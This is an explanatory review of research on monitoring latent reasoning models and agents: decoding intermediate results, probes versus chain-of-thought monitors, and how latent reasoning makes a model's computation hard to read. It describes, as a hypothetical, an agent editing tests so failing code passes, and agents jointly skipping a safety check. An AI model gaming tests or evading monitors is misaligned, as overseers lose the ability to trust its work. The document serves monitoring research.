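In an ordinary reasoning model, a result computed at a high layer can get back to the lower layers only as written text. Latent reasoning models remove this restriction by feeding activations back in as input. They can work through many dependent steps and output only the answer, so researchers would have to use methods that examine the model's internals, instead of the chain of thought, as evidence of its reasoning.

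In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so its output layers can decode an answer after any repetition. This shows which answer the model currently prefers without a trained probe. Cui and Ye ran 30 repetitions on each of 260 four-option questions. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three repetitions but a different option later became the final answer.

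This happened in 32% of cases. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest, and the model had usually abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". Its preferences settled sooner when the wrong options were unrelated to the question.

"Backtracking" may be too strong a term. The definition sets no minimum probability for the leading option, so a slight early preference can count as a commitment. The switch led to the correct answer in only 52% of cases. The chance baseline for the 72% share of abandoned options that were the closest distractor should be a third, not the quarter Cui and Ye use, because their categories cover only the three wrong options and add up to 100%. The result is still well above chance, but it could reflect an unfinished computation improving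 with more repetitions rather than the model detecting a mistake.

Two studies looked for intermediate results in CODI, a different design that trains a model on written reasoning and teaches it to reach the same answers through a short series of vectors. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter version with six vectors. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, then each member recruits 2 others. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. When the researchers applied the model's output matrix to the vectors, the third gave 8 and the fifth gave 16.

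Patching showed that the model uses these values. Replacing a latent vector with the average vector from other problems with the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged. Using an average from problems with different values lowered accuracy and sometimes led the model to the answer expected from the new value. But the latent vectors raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 36.7%, when the model answered directly, to 41.6%.

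Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested longer chains in a CODI model with only three layers. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_t=(s_{t-1}x_t+1)\bmod 50.$$

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the results are 3, then 13, then 16. In chains with two or three steps, the researchers could decode the intermediate results from the latent vectors. In chains with four or more steps, they could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results.

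The results also depended on the modulus. With a prime modulus, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step computation mostly disappeared. Multiplying by a nonzero number modulo a prime never merges two values, so the model needs the full history. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 30, so the model no longer has to distinguish them. Latent reasoning in this model therefore seems to work best when the task lets it discard information.

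High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a latent model follows the intended steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested this throughout training on puzzles that ask which of two categories can be reached through a chain of facts. They changed one fact so that the correct answer switched from A to B, and measured how often a model that had answered A correctly switched too:

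$$\mathrm{CFR}=\Pr(\hat y_{\text{edited}}=B\mid \hat y_{\text{original}}=A).$$

The COCONUT method replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones in stages. Over two of these stages, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the rate at which the model correctly switched its answer after an edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoints selected for accuracy, the correct-switch rate was 16.6% for COCONUT, 3.8% for CODI and 72.5% for a model trained on written reasoning. The COCONUT model was still right 97% of the time when the edit left the answer unchanged, so editing a puzzle did not by itself make the model fail.

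Replacing the latent vectors with noise also changed fewer answers as training went on. When Jin and colleagues trained a model to give open-ended answers to mathematics problems, noise changed more answers as training went on, but this did not happen when the same problems offered two options. Multiple choice may therefore encourage shortcuts, which is a reason to be cautious about results from Huginn too.

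Ferreira and colleagues report that whether latent reasoning is harder to monitor depends on the task and on what the monitor can access. They fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models to rely on hints that contained the correct answer, then tested whether monitors could tell when a hint had changed the model's answer. A probe on the answer's activations was the best monitor in most settings. In mathematics, monitors that read written reasoning did about as well, because the model's answer contradicted its last calculation in 79% of cases where it had relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it had not.

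That contradiction was much rarer in everyday question answering, where a model can write a plausible argument for almost any option. Written reasoning also gave monitors little advantage there. Translating latent vectors into text helped in mathematics but produced mostly useless words for everyday questions.

The type of reasoning did matter when the researchers moved the probes to new datasets without retraining.

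| Reasoning | AUROC, new mathematics | AUROC, new question answering | Change from original question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

Probes for the latent models lost much more on question answering than the other probes did. The written reasoning in this study was also very short, often just two equations, so the comparison may not apply to traces of several thousand tokens, where a monitor has far more text to read.

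### Tool calls and long agent runs

Agents reason between actions, and one of their most basic decisions is whether to call a tool. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model. Steering the RL model with one of its reserved features, at 32 times the normal strength, raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% interval 48 to 82).

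The score counts a call to any tool listed in the prompt as correct, even if the tool doesn't suit the request. In the study's example, the prompt lists seven tools, and the unsteered model asks what the user wants. The steered model makes up a request to split a list into chunks and calls the tool for that. The feature fires mostly on the formatting around tool calls, so it may trigger that formatting rather than represent a judgement that a tool would help.

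The result also doesn't show that RL created the feature. The crosscoder's design prevented the base model from using it, and steering with 38 shared features worked almost as well (62.5 points). The researchers picked the best of many settings and did not repeat the test on new prompts. They didn't check how often a better prompt would have made the base model call a tool. To find a feature for judging whether a tool is needed, researchers could pair requests that need a tool with similar ones that don't, keep the list of tools the same, and test whether steering changes only the decision to call.

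Long agent runs are harder to probe because a behaviour may take hundreds of steps. An agent asked to fix a program might read the tests, fail several times, then edit the tests so that they pass. No single token contains that decision, and much of the relevant information is in files and tool outputs. When the context gets too long, the software may also replace old text with a summary, and the model then loses access to the original activations.

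Researchers could extend Kortukov and colleagues' labelling method to such runs by saving the agent's context and files at every tool call, restarting several times from each point, and recording how often the agent later edits the tests. The probe would predict this rate before the first edit, and researchers would compare it with a monitor given the full log. They should test both on new programs and compare different runs on the same program, so that neither can succeed by recognising which tasks tend to lead to cheating. The method would need a lot of compute, since ten restarts from each of 50 calls would take 500 continuations for a single run.

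### Reasoning spread over several agents

When separate agents plan, check and carry out a task, a probe on any one of them could miss a behaviour that emerges only from their combination. For example, the first agent's reasoning may leave a safety check to the second, while the second's reasoning treats the check as already done. The check is then skipped, even though neither agent's activations need contain a plan to skip it.

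If the agents exchange only text, a monitor can read every message through which they influence each other, but the messages may not show what each agent assumes about the others. Researchers could give two copies of a model different halves of the information needed for a task and vary whether each copy is told that its partner will check the result. They would then train a separate probe on each copy's activations, and a joint probe on both, to predict whether the check takes place. The joint probe would be useful only if it predicted this better than both the separate probes and a monitor that reads all the messages.

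Researchers could then test for a causal effect across agents by changing the first agent's activations along the direction for "my partner will check", letting it write a new message, and seeing whether the second agent's behaviour changes. Giving the second agent the original message while keeping the first agent's activations altered should remove the effect. Agents built from different models would each need their own probe, because their activations don't share a coordinate system.
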